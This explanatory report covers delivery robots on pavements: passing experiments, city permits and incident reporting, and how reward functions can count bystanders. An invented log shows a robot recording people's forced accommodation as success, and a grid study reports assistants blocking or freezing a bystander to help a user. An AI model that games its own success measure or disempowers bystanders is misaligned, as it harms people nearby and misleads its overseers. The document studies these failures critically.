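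The table shows how early the robot and the person were on course to pass at a comfortable distance, in seconds before their closest approach. It also gives the robot's share of the work of avoiding a collision and people's ratings of its competence on a nine-point scale.

| What the robot signalled | Seconds before closest approach | Robot's share of avoidance | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive side (Social Momentum) | 1.63 | 23% | 5.75 |
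| Adaptive side (other version) | 1.16 | 19% | 5.66 |
| Random side | 1.22 | 18% | 5.05 |
| Nothing | 0.28 | 14% | 5.05 |
| Destination | 0.08 | 9% | 4.62 |

People clearly had a convention, since the person and robot passed on the same side in 69% of all encounters. The two robots that let the person choose the side followed it most often, in 81% and 76% of encounters. In this hallway, though, a clear signal helped more than being on the usual side. The random robot followed the convention only about half the time, yet its encounters were settled almost a second earlier than those with the robot that signalled nothing, and people changed speed less abruptly around it.

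Participants didn't like the random robot much, though. They rated it no more competent than the robot that signalled nothing, and some called it aimless or complained that it didn't adapt to them. The timing results also come from an analysis the researchers added afterwards. Participants did not report a significant difference when asked directly how well they could tell where each robot was going.

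Goyal and colleagues repeated the test with 45 other people, who listened to a recording and answered questions on a phone as they walked. Unlike the earlier participants, they did not rate the robots differently, but the adaptive robots still settled encounters about one to one and a half seconds earlier than the one that signalled nothing. A robot may therefore help a distracted pedestrian without being rated more highly, which is a reason not to rely on ratings alone.

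The participants were mostly young people from a university, who met one robot at a time, and the robot moved at only a third of a metre per second. Within those limits, the results suggest that a robot unsure of the local passing side should choose its best guess early and change if the other person moves the same way. This works because the passing side is only a convention. It wouldn't work for the norm against driving between people who are talking, because signalling early and clearly gives them more time to move but the robot still interrupts them.

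### Saying "excuse me" and asking for help

People often apologise when they have to interrupt a conversation, and engineers have given robots phrases for this. For some of their recordings, Marpally and colleagues limited the robot's drivers to three phrases: "Excuse me", "Attention, robot here" and "Please give way". The second only tells people that the robot is there, which may be useful to someone who can't see it. The third assumes that the robot should go first, and a robot that doesn't know the local norms has little basis for that.

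A spoken request also puts pressure on people to respond. *Peek into the ‘White-Box’* followed laboratory work by the same team, in which bystanders found it impolite when a robot asked for help aloud. For the field study in Sydney, where a mock delivery robot kept stopping at a puddle, the team therefore hid the request behind binocular-like lenses. Anyone curious enough to bend down and look saw a picture of the puddle and a message asking for help. The researchers later added a waving flag and a two-note beep to attract attention.

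Individuals or groups helped the robot 29 times in 15.5 hours, about once for every 450 people who passed. In 23 cases they mostly just told it that it could go on, in four they cleared its path, and in two they pushed it. Many enjoyed helping, and one person was worried that somebody's delivery would be late.

An operator couldn't rely on help that rare, but some of the people who walked on were respecting a norm, even if they looked indifferent. Of the 21 people interviewed who had noticed the robot and left, nine hadn't realised that it needed help. Another nine had realised but didn't help. Five of these thought that they shouldn't interfere with somebody else's property, and one said it would be rude to touch the robot.

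A robot could also ask about the norm, but asking two people whether it may go between them interrupts the conversation that the norm protects. It makes more sense for the robot to ask a shopkeeper at a quiet time, or for the operator to ask residents before the robot arrives.

### When making room looks like approval

People help robots far more often by moving than by answering requests. In one ten-second clip from Pelikan and colleagues' study, a restaurant worker was putting out cones around an open basement door when a delivery robot approached. He pulled his trolley back, waited, and pulled it in twice more as the robot turned one way and then the other. He returned to the cones only when the robot had room to pass. In other clips, a pedestrian twisted sideways and lifted a bag to fit between a robot and a lamp post, and someone interrupted their own journey to press a crossing button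 for a robot.

In Tallinn, passers-by freed delivery robots stuck in the snow. Brown and colleagues cite a study by Dobrosovestnova and others arguing that the robots' cuteness encouraged people to help. These strangers may have helped willingly, but they were also doing unpaid work for a company. Reeves and colleagues found the same imbalance on British streets. In the hallway experiment, even the best robot did less than a quarter of the avoiding.

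This is a problem for a robot that learns from experience. The log below is invented, but several of its entries resemble incidents researchers have filmed.

| Time | What the robot did | What people did | What the robot recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:10 | Drove towards two people talking | Stopped talking and stepped back | Gap clear |
| 08:45 | Kept to the middle of a narrow pavement | A man with a pushchair went into the road | No conflict |
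| 12:20 | Said "Excuse me" to a café queue | Three people shuffled apart | Request accepted |
| 12:50 | Braked suddenly | A woman behind it stumbled | Safe stop |
| 17:05 | Got stuck on a kerb | A passer-by pushed it free | Help received |
| 17:30 | Drove towards two people talking | Stepped back, and one shook her head after it had passed | Gap clear |

A program that learned from the last column would count all six cases as successes. The next day, it would be more willing to drive at people who were talking, and more people would have to step back. After a few weeks, regulars might move as soon as they saw the robot, so even their hesitation would disappear from the data. The robot would seem to be fitting in better, but only because people had adapted to it.

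The error comes from a wrong assumption about what people do when they object. Suppose that 95% of people who don't mind the robot step aside for it, and that the program uses a figure of only 50% for those who do mind. Each person who steps aside then nearly doubles the program's estimate of the odds that people approve. Starting from even odds, ten such observations would raise the probability of approval to 99.8%. But most people will move for a 35-kilogram machine whatever they think of it. If 90% of those who mind also step aside, the same ten observations should raise the probability only to 63%.

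Planners that rely on cooperation are especially vulnerable. Trautman's joint model is meant to treat the robot and the pedestrians as equals. If an operator kept retraining it on encounters in which people gave way, it would learn to predict that they nearly always do, and would then behave much like the model he rejected, in which everyone makes way for the robot.

People may also put up with robots for a long time and then object all at once. Pelikan and colleagues suggest that the protests against robotaxis in San Francisco were an extreme result of forgetting the people who accommodate the robots. Those protests would have been hard to predict from a log of smooth encounters.

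### Detecting the error

An operator can measure how much people accommodate its robots by comparing pedestrians' paths when robots are present with their paths when robots are absent. It would need fixed cameras, since a robot can't record a street it isn't on, but it could keep only the pedestrians' coordinates and delete the images. The counts of who swerved on the Arizona campus did not include this comparison.

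Suppose 2% of pedestrians step into the road at a narrow point on days without robots, and 5% do on days with them. If the operator chose the days at random, the robots are the likely cause of the 3-percentage-point increase. If it ran robots only on dry weekdays, the weather or the commuters might explain the difference. The comparison should also include delays, sudden stops and interrupted conversations, because measuring only the distance walked would miss most of the disruption to two people who step back for a robot and then return to their places.

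Some accommodation is normal, since people also make room for each other. A second useful comparison is with a person pushing a trolley of about the robot's size and speed. If people move further or earlier for the robot than for the trolley, they are showing it more than the usual courtesy, perhaps because they don't trust it to move over.

The operator could also track the robot's share of avoidance, as Goyal and colleagues did. Their measure compares what happened at each moment with what would have happened if the robot or the person had kept the same speed and direction. If the robot's share falls over several months while conflicts stay rare, people are probably doing more of the avoiding.

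Another check is to have the robot sometimes be more polite than its estimates require. At random times, it could go round two people talking even though it has learned that people move apart to let it through. If the two stay where they are and keep talking, the robot's approach had been making people move. This check only makes the robot more considerate, so it is easier to justify than deliberately driving at people who never agreed to an experiment.

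These measurements don't show whether people minded, so someone also has to ask a sample of those who stepped aside. The interviews in Sydney show why that sample should include people who walked on without a word as well as those who stopped to help.

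## Turning local expectations into permits and rules

An operator that interviewed the people who stepped aside for its robots might learn that many of them minded, but it would still decide for itself how to respond. A city can make that decision instead. At a public hearing, a resident can object to having robots on her street at all, whereas a program that infers norms only estimates how a robot should behave once it is there. A city can also choose between groups whose needs conflict. A restaurant owner who wants cheaper deliveries and a wheelchair user who wants clear ramps may each be right about what they need, and more data on pedestrians' paths won't determine which of them should give way. If the choice turns out badly, the city can withdraw its permission.

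### Limits, bans and charges

Governments have used these powers in very different ways.

| Place | Measure | Top speed on pavements | Other limits | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Testing permits, 2017 | 3 mph | 3 robots per company, 9 in all | News reports still cited the restrictions in late 2025 |
| Toronto | Ban, 2021 | None | No robots on pavements or in bike lanes | News reports still cited the ban in late 2025 |
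| Chicago | Pilot, approved 2022 | 5 mph, according to the companies | Permits tied to zones | Ends in May 2027 unless the council acts |
| Philadelphia | Proposed $1,000 surcharge, 2026 | 12 mph under state law | 550 pounds under state law | Robots still expanding in October 2026 |
| Japan | National law, 2023 | 6 km/h (3.7 mph) | 120 cm long, 70 cm wide | In force |

The San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) allows delivery robots on pavements only for testing. A human operator must stay within 30 feet of each robot, which must keep to industrial districts and make a warning noise. A permit lasts 180 days, and two extensions can bring the total to 360. There would be so few robots that most residents would never meet one. The terms also make commercial delivery pointless, since a company that pays someone to walk near the robot could have that person carry the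 food.

The ordinance gives residents several chances to object. A company that applies for a permit must post notices, the public then has 20 days to comment, and the director of public works holds a hearing on each application. An appeal to the elected Board of Supervisors costs $300, which the clerk may waive for neighbourhood groups and people who can't afford it. If a company breaks the conditions of its permit and creates a significant risk to public safety, the director must revoke the permit, and the company can't get another.

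Toronto's council went further and banned the robots at the request of the city's Accessibility Advisory Committee. CBS News' *Hundreds of Chicago residents sign petition to pause robot delivery pilot program* mentions both cities as places that took a harder line than Chicago. A ban prevents robots from blocking ramps, but the city never finds out whether a well-behaved robot would have been acceptable. Glendale, California, adopted a moratorium in 2026. A moratorium gives a council time to write rules before more people have to live with the robots, but the pause itself produces no evidence about what the rules should be.

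### When the state has already decided

An American city can use these powers only as far as its state allows. *Section 8517* of the Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes (2020) lets a municipality prohibit robots in a pedestrian area if it determines, after consulting the operator, that they would be a hazard there. A municipality can also allow robots on some faster roads, but the statutes otherwise bar municipalities from regulating how the robots operate.

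Pennsylvania's limits are loose. According to the state's *Apply to Operate a Personal Delivery Device*, a delivery robot counts as a pedestrian, may weigh up to 550 pounds unloaded, and may travel at up to 12 miles an hour among people on foot. Pittsburgh City Paper reported that Washington state's weight limit is 120 pounds, and that pedestrian and accessibility advocates and labour unions had opposed the Pennsylvania law.

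The word "hazard" limits what a Pennsylvania city can regulate. The city can act when a robot is dangerous, but it has little power over one that is only a nuisance, such as a robot that drives between two people talking or makes people in a queue move apart.

This law became an issue in Philadelphia soon after Uber's delivery robots arrived in March 2026. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Philadelphia lawmakers are skeptical of delivery robots cluttering Center City sidewalks* reports that council member Jeffery Young proposed a $1,000 surcharge on each delivery by a pavement robot, which the delivery company would pay. The charge is far more than a food delivery is worth, so it would work as a ban, and the newspaper noted that it could invite a lawsuit. Ben Waxman, who represents part of the area in the state legislature, asked the council to identify narrow or crowded pavements where robots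 would be a hazard and keep them off those, an approach that fits the statute better.

Young's bill had no hearing date in May. *Philly delivery robots expand to Grubhub and Wonder* (Cuffe, 2026) reports that by October the robots were expanding to two more food services despite protests and vandalism, which would hardly have been possible with the surcharge in force. Later that month another council member, Jim Harrity, proposed a tax on companies that sell services performed by machines instead of workers. PhillyVoice's *Philly considers new tax on Uber Eats robots and Waymo driverless taxis* (2026) gives delivery robots and automated freight vehicles as examples. The money would help replace lost wage tax and would pay for free transit passes for poorer residents, according to WHYY's *Philly council member proposes tax on driverless vehicles, delivery robots* (2026). Harrity's tax addresses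 the loss of jobs rather than the crowding of pavements, so it would give companies no new reason to send their robots round a queue.

Japan set its rules nationally. Since April 2023, its Road Traffic Act has let remotely operated robots use pavements under roughly the same rules as pedestrians, provided they give way to people and carry an emergency stop device. Operators notify the prefecture's public safety commission, which oversees the police, but don't need a city's permission. The robots must be slow everywhere in the country, but the procedure has no equivalent of San Francisco's hearing on each application.

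### How Chicago's pilot grew

In July 2022 Chicago's mayor, Lori Lightfoot, introduced an ordinance to allow delivery robots under a permit for businesses that fit no existing licence, and the council approved it that year. City of Chicago's *Personal Delivery Device (PDD) Pilot Program Introduced to City Council* (2022) describes a small two-year trial in which permits would confine the robots to particular zones. The city's transport commissioner wanted to know whether the robots could replace vehicle trips "without inconveniencing other sidewalk users". Officials also expected to assess the trial partway through and check complaints to 311, the city's non-emergency line, according to Supply Chain Dive.

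For two years there was little to assess. Coco received its licence in November 2024 and began deliveries the following month in West Loop and Fulton Market, two districts near the city centre. Axios' *Some Chicago residents want to pause delivery robots* (2025) reports that Serve started in September 2025 and that its delivery area covered 14 neighbourhoods. Serve launched with 50 robots. By spring 2026 the two companies had about 100 between them, according to *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026), a news article reposted by the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP robotics laboratory.

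Josh Robertson, who lives on the North Side, liked the robots at first. Then one came towards him and his family on a walk, its headlights on, and they got out of its way without thinking. He told CBS News that people do this for vehicles, but that this vehicle was in the pedestrians' space. He started a petition asking the city to pause the pilot, publish what it knew about safety and disabled access, and hold a public hearing on the evidence and the effect on local jobs.

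The petition had about 800 signatures in the autumn of 2025, about 2,350 by 8 December, and more than 4,300 by the following May. It also had a box where people could describe incidents. Early reports most often described obstruction, with robots stopping in the middle of pavements and crossings. Some reports involved people using wheelchairs, walkers or crutches, and others described collisions. In December the organisers passed on a few reports of robots getting in the way of emergency vehicles.

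Jordan (2025), in *Thousands sign petition to pause robot deliveries after alleged crashes, obstructions*, reports that some people said robots had hurt them. Anthony Jonas turned a corner near his flat, stumbled over a robot and hit his eyelid on the flag meant to make it visible. He needed stitches. Caity Collins, who works at a restaurant in Lincoln Park, said a robot ran into the back of her leg.

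### One ward refuses and two bus shelters break

Chicago elects an alderman from each of its 50 wards. In early 2026, the delivery robot companies Coco and Serve wanted to expand across the whole 1st Ward, where Coco already operated in one small area. Alderman Daniel La Spata surveyed his constituents and reported in *Delivery Robots in the 1st Ward* (1st Ward Newsletter, 2026) that 83.7% of respondents strongly disagreed with expansion. He left Coco's existing area unchanged but announced that neither company would expand. He accepted that car deliveries add to congestion but wanted a different solution.

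Hundreds of people in a ward of roughly 55,000 chose to answer the survey, so it is a poor estimate of what the average resident thought. But La Spata had to decide whether to give permission, and the survey gave him a clear objection from people who cared enough to reply. The companies' navigation data couldn't have supplied it, because their robots had not yet driven on most of those streets.

On 22 March a Serve robot drove through a glass panel of a bus shelter in West Town. Two days later a Coco robot broke another shelter about two miles away. Nobody was hurt. Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, said three sensors had failed to detect the glass at the same time. Carl Hansen of Coco blamed dim light and a remote operator who had decided to go through the shelter to avoid a post.

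Serve changed its software so that its robots slow down near bus shelters. It also updated the software that interprets sensor data, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567*. Coco told its operators never to drive through a shelter, even if the way looked clear. Coco's instruction does more for bystanders, because a robot shouldn't drive through a place where people are waiting for a bus, even if its sensors detect everything around it.

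Both companies said they took the crashes seriously, and the city made them responsible for the repairs. Serve later put an advertisement on the West Town shelter, written as an apology from the robot. Coco said it had not hit a structure like this in more than a million miles of deliveries. Mayor Brandon Johnson said the pilot was "serving its purpose" by letting the city see what needed to improve, according to Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago*. His argument is reasonable if the city acts on what it sees, though people waiting for a bus had not agreed to take part in the pilot.

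The software was still causing unexpected behaviour in September, when several Coco robots left their station at once, rerouted together and blocked a pavement. According to ABC7 Chicago's *Delivery robots clog Chicago sidewalk* (2026), the company blamed a deployment error, apologised and said it had added safeguards.

Other parts of Chicago have been more welcoming. In June, Alderman Will Hall of the 6th Ward, on the South Side, and Serve hosted a lunch where nearly 100 people met the robots, according to Serve Robotics' *“Free Lunch on the Robots” Comes to Chicago’s 6th Ward*. CBS News' *Serve Robotics expands food delivery robot service to Chicago's South Side* reports that Serve has also expanded to three South Side neighbourhoods with more than 48,000 residents. Guests at a free lunch are no more representative of residents than the respondents to La Spata's survey. Still, wards may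 want different things, and a permit tied to zones can accommodate that. The council must decide by May 2027 whether the robots can keep operating at all.

### What complaints can show

By 8 December 2025, people had submitted about 350 incident reports to the petition. For all of 2025, the companies reported only a handful of safety incidents to the city over nearly 30,000 miles of pavement. If "a handful" means five, the companies reported one incident per 6,000 miles, compared with one per 86 miles in the petition.

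The rates differ by a factor of 70 because they count different things. CBS News reports that the companies' permits require them to report injuries, so the official figures might never include an incident in which a robot made someone in a wheelchair turn back. The petition's website, *Chicago sidewalks are for people*, says that more than 900 people had used the incident box by February 2026, but some of them had used it to express worries about surveillance. There are therefore more entries than incidents, and nobody has checked every entry.

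Even injuries can be hard to count. A *Chicago Tribune* article republished by Government Technology describes a 33-year-old man who tripped over a Serve robot on his way to a bus and needed stitches and a tetanus shot. He may well be Anthony Jonas, in which case two news stories describe the same accident. Serve's representative said that the person had walked away with no visible marks, but that the company later processed a claim.

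The number of complaints also depends on how easy it is to complain. A Philadelphia woman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that reporting a robot took about ten phone calls and half a day. Chicago added a category for robots to its 311 system only in December 2025, three months after Serve arrived, so the lack of earlier complaints there doesn't show that residents had no objections. Two months later, the city's inspector general criticised the whole 311 system in *OIG Finds Lack of Clarity, Transparency in the 311 Request Process* (2026).

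This makes it risky to compare neighbourhoods by their complaint counts. Suppose one in ten people blocked by a robot complains in a ward where campaigners have been handing out flyers, and one in a hundred does in another ward. If the first ward sends in 40 complaints about blocked pavements and the second sends 10, the robots blocked 400 people in the first and 1,000 in the second, so the ward with fewer complaints had the bigger problem. Most of the petition's early complaints came from the North Side, where Robertson handed out his flyers and where many of the robots were, so they can't show which part of the city had the most trouble per robot.

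A rise in reports over time is just as ambiguous. The petition's reports more than doubled between December and February, but the campaign was also getting far more publicity. The two broken shelters aren't good evidence of a crash rate either. Vijay Kumar, the dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, suspected that changing light had made the glass hard to detect. Both crashes happened under cloud at about the same temperature, so they may share a cause and not be fully independent.

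Complaints are much better at showing that a problem exists and how it happens. One credible account of a flag cutting somebody's eyelid is enough reason to examine the flag, even if it happened only once. People who complain can also say which expectation the robot broke, as Robertson did when he objected to a vehicle in a pedestrian's space.

To find out how common a problem is, a city has to ask people who didn't come forward. Alexander's students in San José stopped people in the street and surveyed them using a protocol from the city. A survey like that, repeated at times and places chosen at random, would give officials a proportion they could compare between wards, though it would still miss anyone who had started to avoid the street.

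### Slower than cars, but on the pavement

The companies' best argument is that their robots replace delivery cars, which are more dangerous to pedestrians. Serve's Vignesh Ram told Jordan that a robot carries 1/3,000 of a car's kinetic energy, which is half the mass times the square of the speed and determines much of the damage in a crash. A 150-pound robot like those in Philadelphia has about 170 joules at 5 miles an hour, and a 1,500-kilogram car at 30 miles an hour has about 135,000, or 800 times as much. The exact ratio depends on the vehicles and speeds, but a pedestrian would much rather be hit by the robot.

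The advantage shrinks under looser rules. A robot at Pennsylvania's limits of 550 pounds and 12 miles an hour would have about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, more than 20 times as much as the one in Philadelphia.

Kashani also argues that every robot trip saves a car trip. If that were true, the robots would make the roads safer and less crowded, including for people who never order anything. But Serve's robots deliver within about a mile and a half, a distance that suits bicycle couriers and that some customers would walk. A robot delivery that replaces a bicycle delivery saves no car trip. The companies could help settle this by publishing how couriers made the same deliveries before the robots came.

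Residents compare the pavement with robots to the pavement before them. Kyle Lucas of Better Streets Chicago, a group that campaigns for pedestrians, pointed out that no vehicles had been smashing through bus shelters before the robots arrived. On this view, people on the pavement aren't reassured that a car would have hit harder, because the car would have been in the road. Robertson adds that the pavement has to be safe and accessible for everyone, which he considers non-negotiable.

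Both comparisons can be right about the same robot. If it replaces a car, the total danger on a street probably falls, but some of the remaining danger shifts from people crossing the road to people on the pavement, including those least able to step aside. The customer and the restaurant also gain, which is why La Spata asked what the city and its residents get. Some residents don't feel they have lost much. Bayard Elfvin, whose security camera filmed the crash in West Town, said the robots didn't really bother him.

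Measuring risk cannot settle how a council should weigh a safer crossing against a more crowded pavement, but the council can at least insist on knowing how large each effect is before it votes.

### What "yield to pedestrians" leaves open

Laws on delivery robots rely heavily on a duty to give way. San Francisco requires robots to yield to pedestrians and bicycles, and Pennsylvania has the same rule for pedestrian areas. The D.C. Code's *Operation of a personal delivery device* gives a robot the rights and duties of a pedestrian, except that it must yield to traffic. *Personal Delivery Devices*, from the District's transport department (DDOT), requires robots always to yield to pedestrians.

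A robot can obey this rule and still behave badly. When Robertson's family jumped aside, the robot had no chance to yield, so it is hard to say it failed to yield. A robot that drives straight at people will rarely break the rule if they always move out of its way first.

The rule doesn't specify how early a robot must yield, either. A robot complies whether it moves aside 8 metres from a pedestrian or brakes half a metre away. The rule also doesn't cover what to do when two people need different things. On a narrow pavement, a robot that stops for a woman coming the other way may block a man behind it. Stopping can even obstruct the person the robot is yielding to, as when it stops for a wheelchair user at the foot of a ramp and traps her there.

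The two people talking on the pavement are standing still, so they have no path for the robot to give way to. It could drive between them without clearly breaking any of these laws.

A city could write narrower rules that an inspector could check against the robot's own log, such as a ban on stopping on a ramp or a requirement to move over at a set distance. But numerical limits, like fixed clearances, suit some places badly, and they can be far too generous. The Los Angeles transport department's *Personal Delivery Devices (PDD) Rules & Guidelines* (2021) counts a robot as "dwelling" rather than parked until it has been inactive for more than an hour, although people waiting to get past lose patience in seconds.

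The alternative is a broad standard. The D.C. Code also forbids a robot to interfere unreasonably with traffic, which might cover one that hesitates in front of a queue. Someone then has to decide what is unreasonable, usually after a complaint.

Serve's response to its crash suggests a more practical method. Its robots now behave differently near bus shelters because the company knows where the shelters are. A permit could require the same for places that residents identify, such as a school gate at the end of the day or the pavement outside a café where people queue. The City of Boston gathered this kind of local knowledge at workshops with younger and older residents, and included their ideas about how robots should behave in the application companies must complete. Robots would then not have to learn by trial and error that parents wait outside a school, though they would still have to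 recognise conversations for themselves, because a map can't include every one.

### What a permit could require

Companies could report much more than injuries. Washington, DC, also asks about property damage, and San Francisco's ordinance requires monthly figures on complaints, malfunctions, tampering and collisions. A city could also ask for every stop of more than 30 seconds on a ramp or crossing, and each time a remote operator took over. The robots' logs should already contain most of this, so the city wouldn't have to rely on complaints. Companies should also report the miles and hours their robots travelled in each neighbourhood, which officials need to turn counts into rates. Publishing the figures would meet one of the Chicago petition's main demands.

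Before a fleet starts work, the city could pay disabled residents to test it on the streets it will use. The tests can be based on the interviews with blind pedestrians and the cases of blocked ramps. Someone with a white cane should meet a robot that has stopped and gone quiet, someone with a guide dog should meet one head-on, and someone in a power wheelchair should come up a ramp while a robot is waiting at the top. The testers should also meet a robot that has broken down. On a pavement six feet wide, a robot of Pennsylvania's maximum width, 32 inches, leaves 40 inches if it stops against the wall. That is only 4 inches more than the minimum width for a wheelchair route under US accessibility standards, and a café chair would take up those 4 inches. The testers, rather than the company, should decide whether the robot passed. They should repeat the tests after any major software update,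 since one update can change how every robot in the fleet behaves.

Each robot also needs a contact who can act immediately. Washington, DC, requires the company's details on the robot and a process for removing one that breaks down. Kashani said in an interview with the radio station WBEZ, reported by Audacy, that people can contact Serve and that it answers every email. But email doesn't help someone stuck in the road in front of a blocked ramp. A permit could require a phone line that a person answers whenever robots are out, with the number in Braille and print, and limit how long the caller waits for the robot to move. An emergency stop like the one Japan requires would help when a robot is about to hit somebody, but a robot stopped across a ramp needs someone to drive it off, and both companies already have staff who can take control remotely.

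## Writing bystanders into an agent's objective

A permit can forbid a robot from waiting on a ramp, but it can't list every way a robot might inconvenience someone. In the cases a permit doesn't cover, the robot does whatever scores best under its reward function, so its treatment of bystanders depends heavily on whose interests its designers included in that function.

### Twenty seconds for the customer

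Suppose a delivery robot can reach a customer by a quiet lane or by a shortcut along a narrow pavement. The shortcut gets the coffee there 20 seconds sooner. It also makes fifteen pedestrians slow down or step aside, which costs each of them 2 seconds. An agent that optimises only for its user compares the routes like this:

score = time saved for the user

The shortcut scores 20 and the lane scores 0, so the robot takes the shortcut. The pedestrians lose 30 seconds in total, more than the customer gains, but the robot would make the same choice if they lost two minutes each. Leaving people out of a reward function has the same effect as giving them a weight of zero, even if the designer never thought of it as a decision about them.

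The obvious repair is to subtract what bystanders lose:

score = time saved for users − w × total time lost by bystanders

If w is 1, a second of a pedestrian's time counts as much as a second of the customer's. The shortcut then scores 20 − 30 = −10 and the robot takes the lane. If w is 0.5, the shortcut scores 5 and the robot takes it. The robot switches from the shortcut to the lane when w rises above about 0.67.

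Suppose the robot also blocks a woman in a wheelchair, who loses four minutes turning back and going round because the two of them can't fit past each other. Bystanders now lose 270 seconds in all, and with w at 1 the shortcut scores −250, so the robot sensibly avoids it. But if the robot is carrying orders for fifteen customers, each of whom would get their coffee 20 seconds sooner, they gain 300 seconds in all and the score rises to +30. The robot then takes the shortcut, even though the woman bears almost nine-tenths of the bystanders' delay and each customer gains only 20 seconds.

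If 135 pedestrians each lost 2 seconds, the total would also be 270 seconds, but hardly anyone would think that was as bad. Once the robot has added the losses together, it can't tell these cases apart.

The robot may not even have the right number to add. If the woman gives up and goes home, a log of delays has no figure for her because she never completes her journey, and the recorded loss goes back to 30 seconds. With just two orders on board, the robot would gain 40 seconds and take the shortcut as though she weren't there. It is also unclear how many seconds a missed hospital appointment should count for.

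Somebody also has to choose w. The operator has a reason to keep it low, since its customers pay and the pedestrians don't. The same goes for the 20-second penalty for driving through a conversation in the earlier norm-inference example. It would be better if a body that answers to the people on the pavement, such as a city council, set the weight and the operator supplied the estimates of delay. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but a fair weight doesn't help the woman much if enough customers are waiting.

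### Other ways to count, and limits on counting

A designer could instead have the robot minimise the largest loss that any one person suffers. When the woman is on the pavement, she loses 240 seconds if the robot takes the shortcut. If it takes the lane, nobody loses more than the 20 seconds a customer waits, so the robot takes the lane however many customers there are. Without her, the largest loss on the shortcut is 2 seconds, so the robot would take it even if a thousand pedestrians had to step aside.

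That last result depends on treating a slower delivery as a loss to the customer. If the baseline is instead a street without robots, the lane leaves nobody worse off and is always the best option. The Chicago residents who compared their pavements with how they were before the robots used this baseline, and no formula can show that they were wrong to do so.

Squaring each loss before adding them up is a compromise. One delay of 240 seconds then counts as 57,600, while 135 delays of 2 seconds count as 540 in total. This separates two cases that the plain sum scores about the same, but someone still has to decide how steeply the penalty should rise with the length of a delay.

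A *hard constraint* removes some actions from the comparison. A robot that must never block somebody's only way forward won't take the shortcut, however many customers would benefit. This suits the woman's case better than any weight. But it only works for harms that somebody thought to list and that the robot can recognise. A robot that doesn't detect that she can't step off the kerb will treat the constraint as satisfied. Constraints can also rule out every action. If a robot must never delay anyone by even a second, then on a busy pavement it can neither move nor stay where it is without breaking the rule. So a designer should probably keep constraints for severe losses and leave the 2-second delays to a weighted sum.

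*Side-effect penalties* are an attempt to avoid writing the list. The designer penalises the agent for changes to the world that its task didn't require, usually measured against what would have happened if it had done nothing. One version, relative reachability, penalises making situations harder to reach than they would otherwise have been. Another, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in the agent's own ability to achieve a set of other objectives. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* that this literature has mostly dealt with passive parts of the environment, such as objects that an agent breaks (the usual example is a vase) or puts out of reach.

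A robot that waits at the top of a ramp for two minutes doesn't break anything. It can drive off at any time, so no situation has become unreachable, and its own abilities are as good as before. A penalty measured against doing nothing is even worse here, because sitting still on the ramp counts as doing nothing. These penalties may well stop a robot from crushing a flower bed, but a person stuck below the robot on the ramp hardly affects the score.

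A robot can also subtract from its objective the expected penalties for breaking norms it has learned. This covers courtesies that counting seconds of delay would miss, such as not splitting up a conversation. But the robot learns little about people who have stopped using the street, because they aren't there to react. It will also learn any unfair local norms.

### Leaving people their options

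All of these remedies require the designer to know something about what bystanders mind. Researchers in reinforcement learning have also tried to make agents considerate towards people whose goals they don't know. One approach adds to the agent's own reward an estimate of how well others could do afterwards, averaged over the goals they might have:

score = own reward + α × average success that others could have afterwards

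Suppose a robot can park at the foot of a ramp or drive on for 3 more seconds. A passer-by might be heading for any of ten places, and parking at the ramp would block the way to four of them. If α is worth 10 seconds, parking there scores 10 × 0.6 = 6 and driving on scores −3 + 10 × 1 = 7, so the robot drives on. The robot doesn't need to know where the passer-by is going, but its designer has to supply the ten places and the probability of each.

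*Empowerment* doesn't require even that list. It measures how much a person's own actions affect what happens next, using mutual information, which is how much one can learn about where she ends up from knowing her moves. Suppose the woman in the wheelchair is equally likely to make any of four moves, and each takes her to a different place. Knowing her move then gives 2 bits of information about where she ends up. If a robot blocks two of the moves, so that both leave her where she was, the figure drops to 1.5 bits. If it blocks all four, she stays where she is whichever move she chooses, so her empowerment is 0.

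Previous researchers had used empowerment, or a simpler count of available choices, to train agents that help a person. Yang and colleagues say this work mostly involved one assistant and one human, or treated anyone else present as an adversary. They asked what happens to a bystander.

They measure a person's empowerment over the next few steps, then add it up along the whole run, with later moments counting for less. Then they compare the assistant with a reference assistant in the same place:

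disempowerment = bystander's total with the reference assistant − bystander's total with the trained assistant

A positive result means that the trained assistant has reduced the bystander's influence, which can happen even if every place remains reachable. If strangers would carry the wheelchair down the kerb, the woman could still get to the road, but not through her own actions. Her empowerment would therefore fall even though a measure of reachability would show no loss.

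Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the bystander is disempowered. They define a *tradeoff action* as one that raises the user's empowerment and lowers the bystander's, each by at least a set amount. The bystander ends up worse off if the trained assistant picks such actions often enough that the losses outweigh any gains from the rest of the assistant's behaviour. For example, if the assistant picks them three more times than the reference assistant would, and each lowers the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2, the bystander loses at least 0.6. If everything else the assistant does raises the bystander's empowerment by at most 0.5, the net loss is at least 0.1. The result is little more than arithmetic, but it is useful because it traces the harm to the assistant's choices rather than to the environment alone, since a narrow passage harms the bystander only when something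 blocks it.

### What happened in the grid

To see how often this happens, Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small simulated worlds. Each is a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander walk to their own goals, and whenever one arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Both follow fixed path-planning programs, while the assistant learns from a reward that depends only on the user.

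The team trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's current goal and help with it. They gave the assistants four levels of ability and used 100 random layouts for each level. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an assistant that acted at random.

| What the assistant could do | Maximise the user's empowerment | Infer the user's goal |
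|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives gave similar results for the weaker assistants, and the differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance. The results differed more for the stronger assistants. Yang and colleagues think that an assistant working towards an inferred goal treats the bystander's movements as noise, which it can remove by freezing the bystander. The other assistant computed the user's empowerment on the assumption that the bystander would move at random, so it had already allowed for those movements and had less reason to stop them.

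More ability didn't always make things worse for the bystander. An assistant that could move any box from anywhere had more ways to help the user than one that had to stand beside the boxes, but when maximising empowerment, it got in the bystander's way less often.

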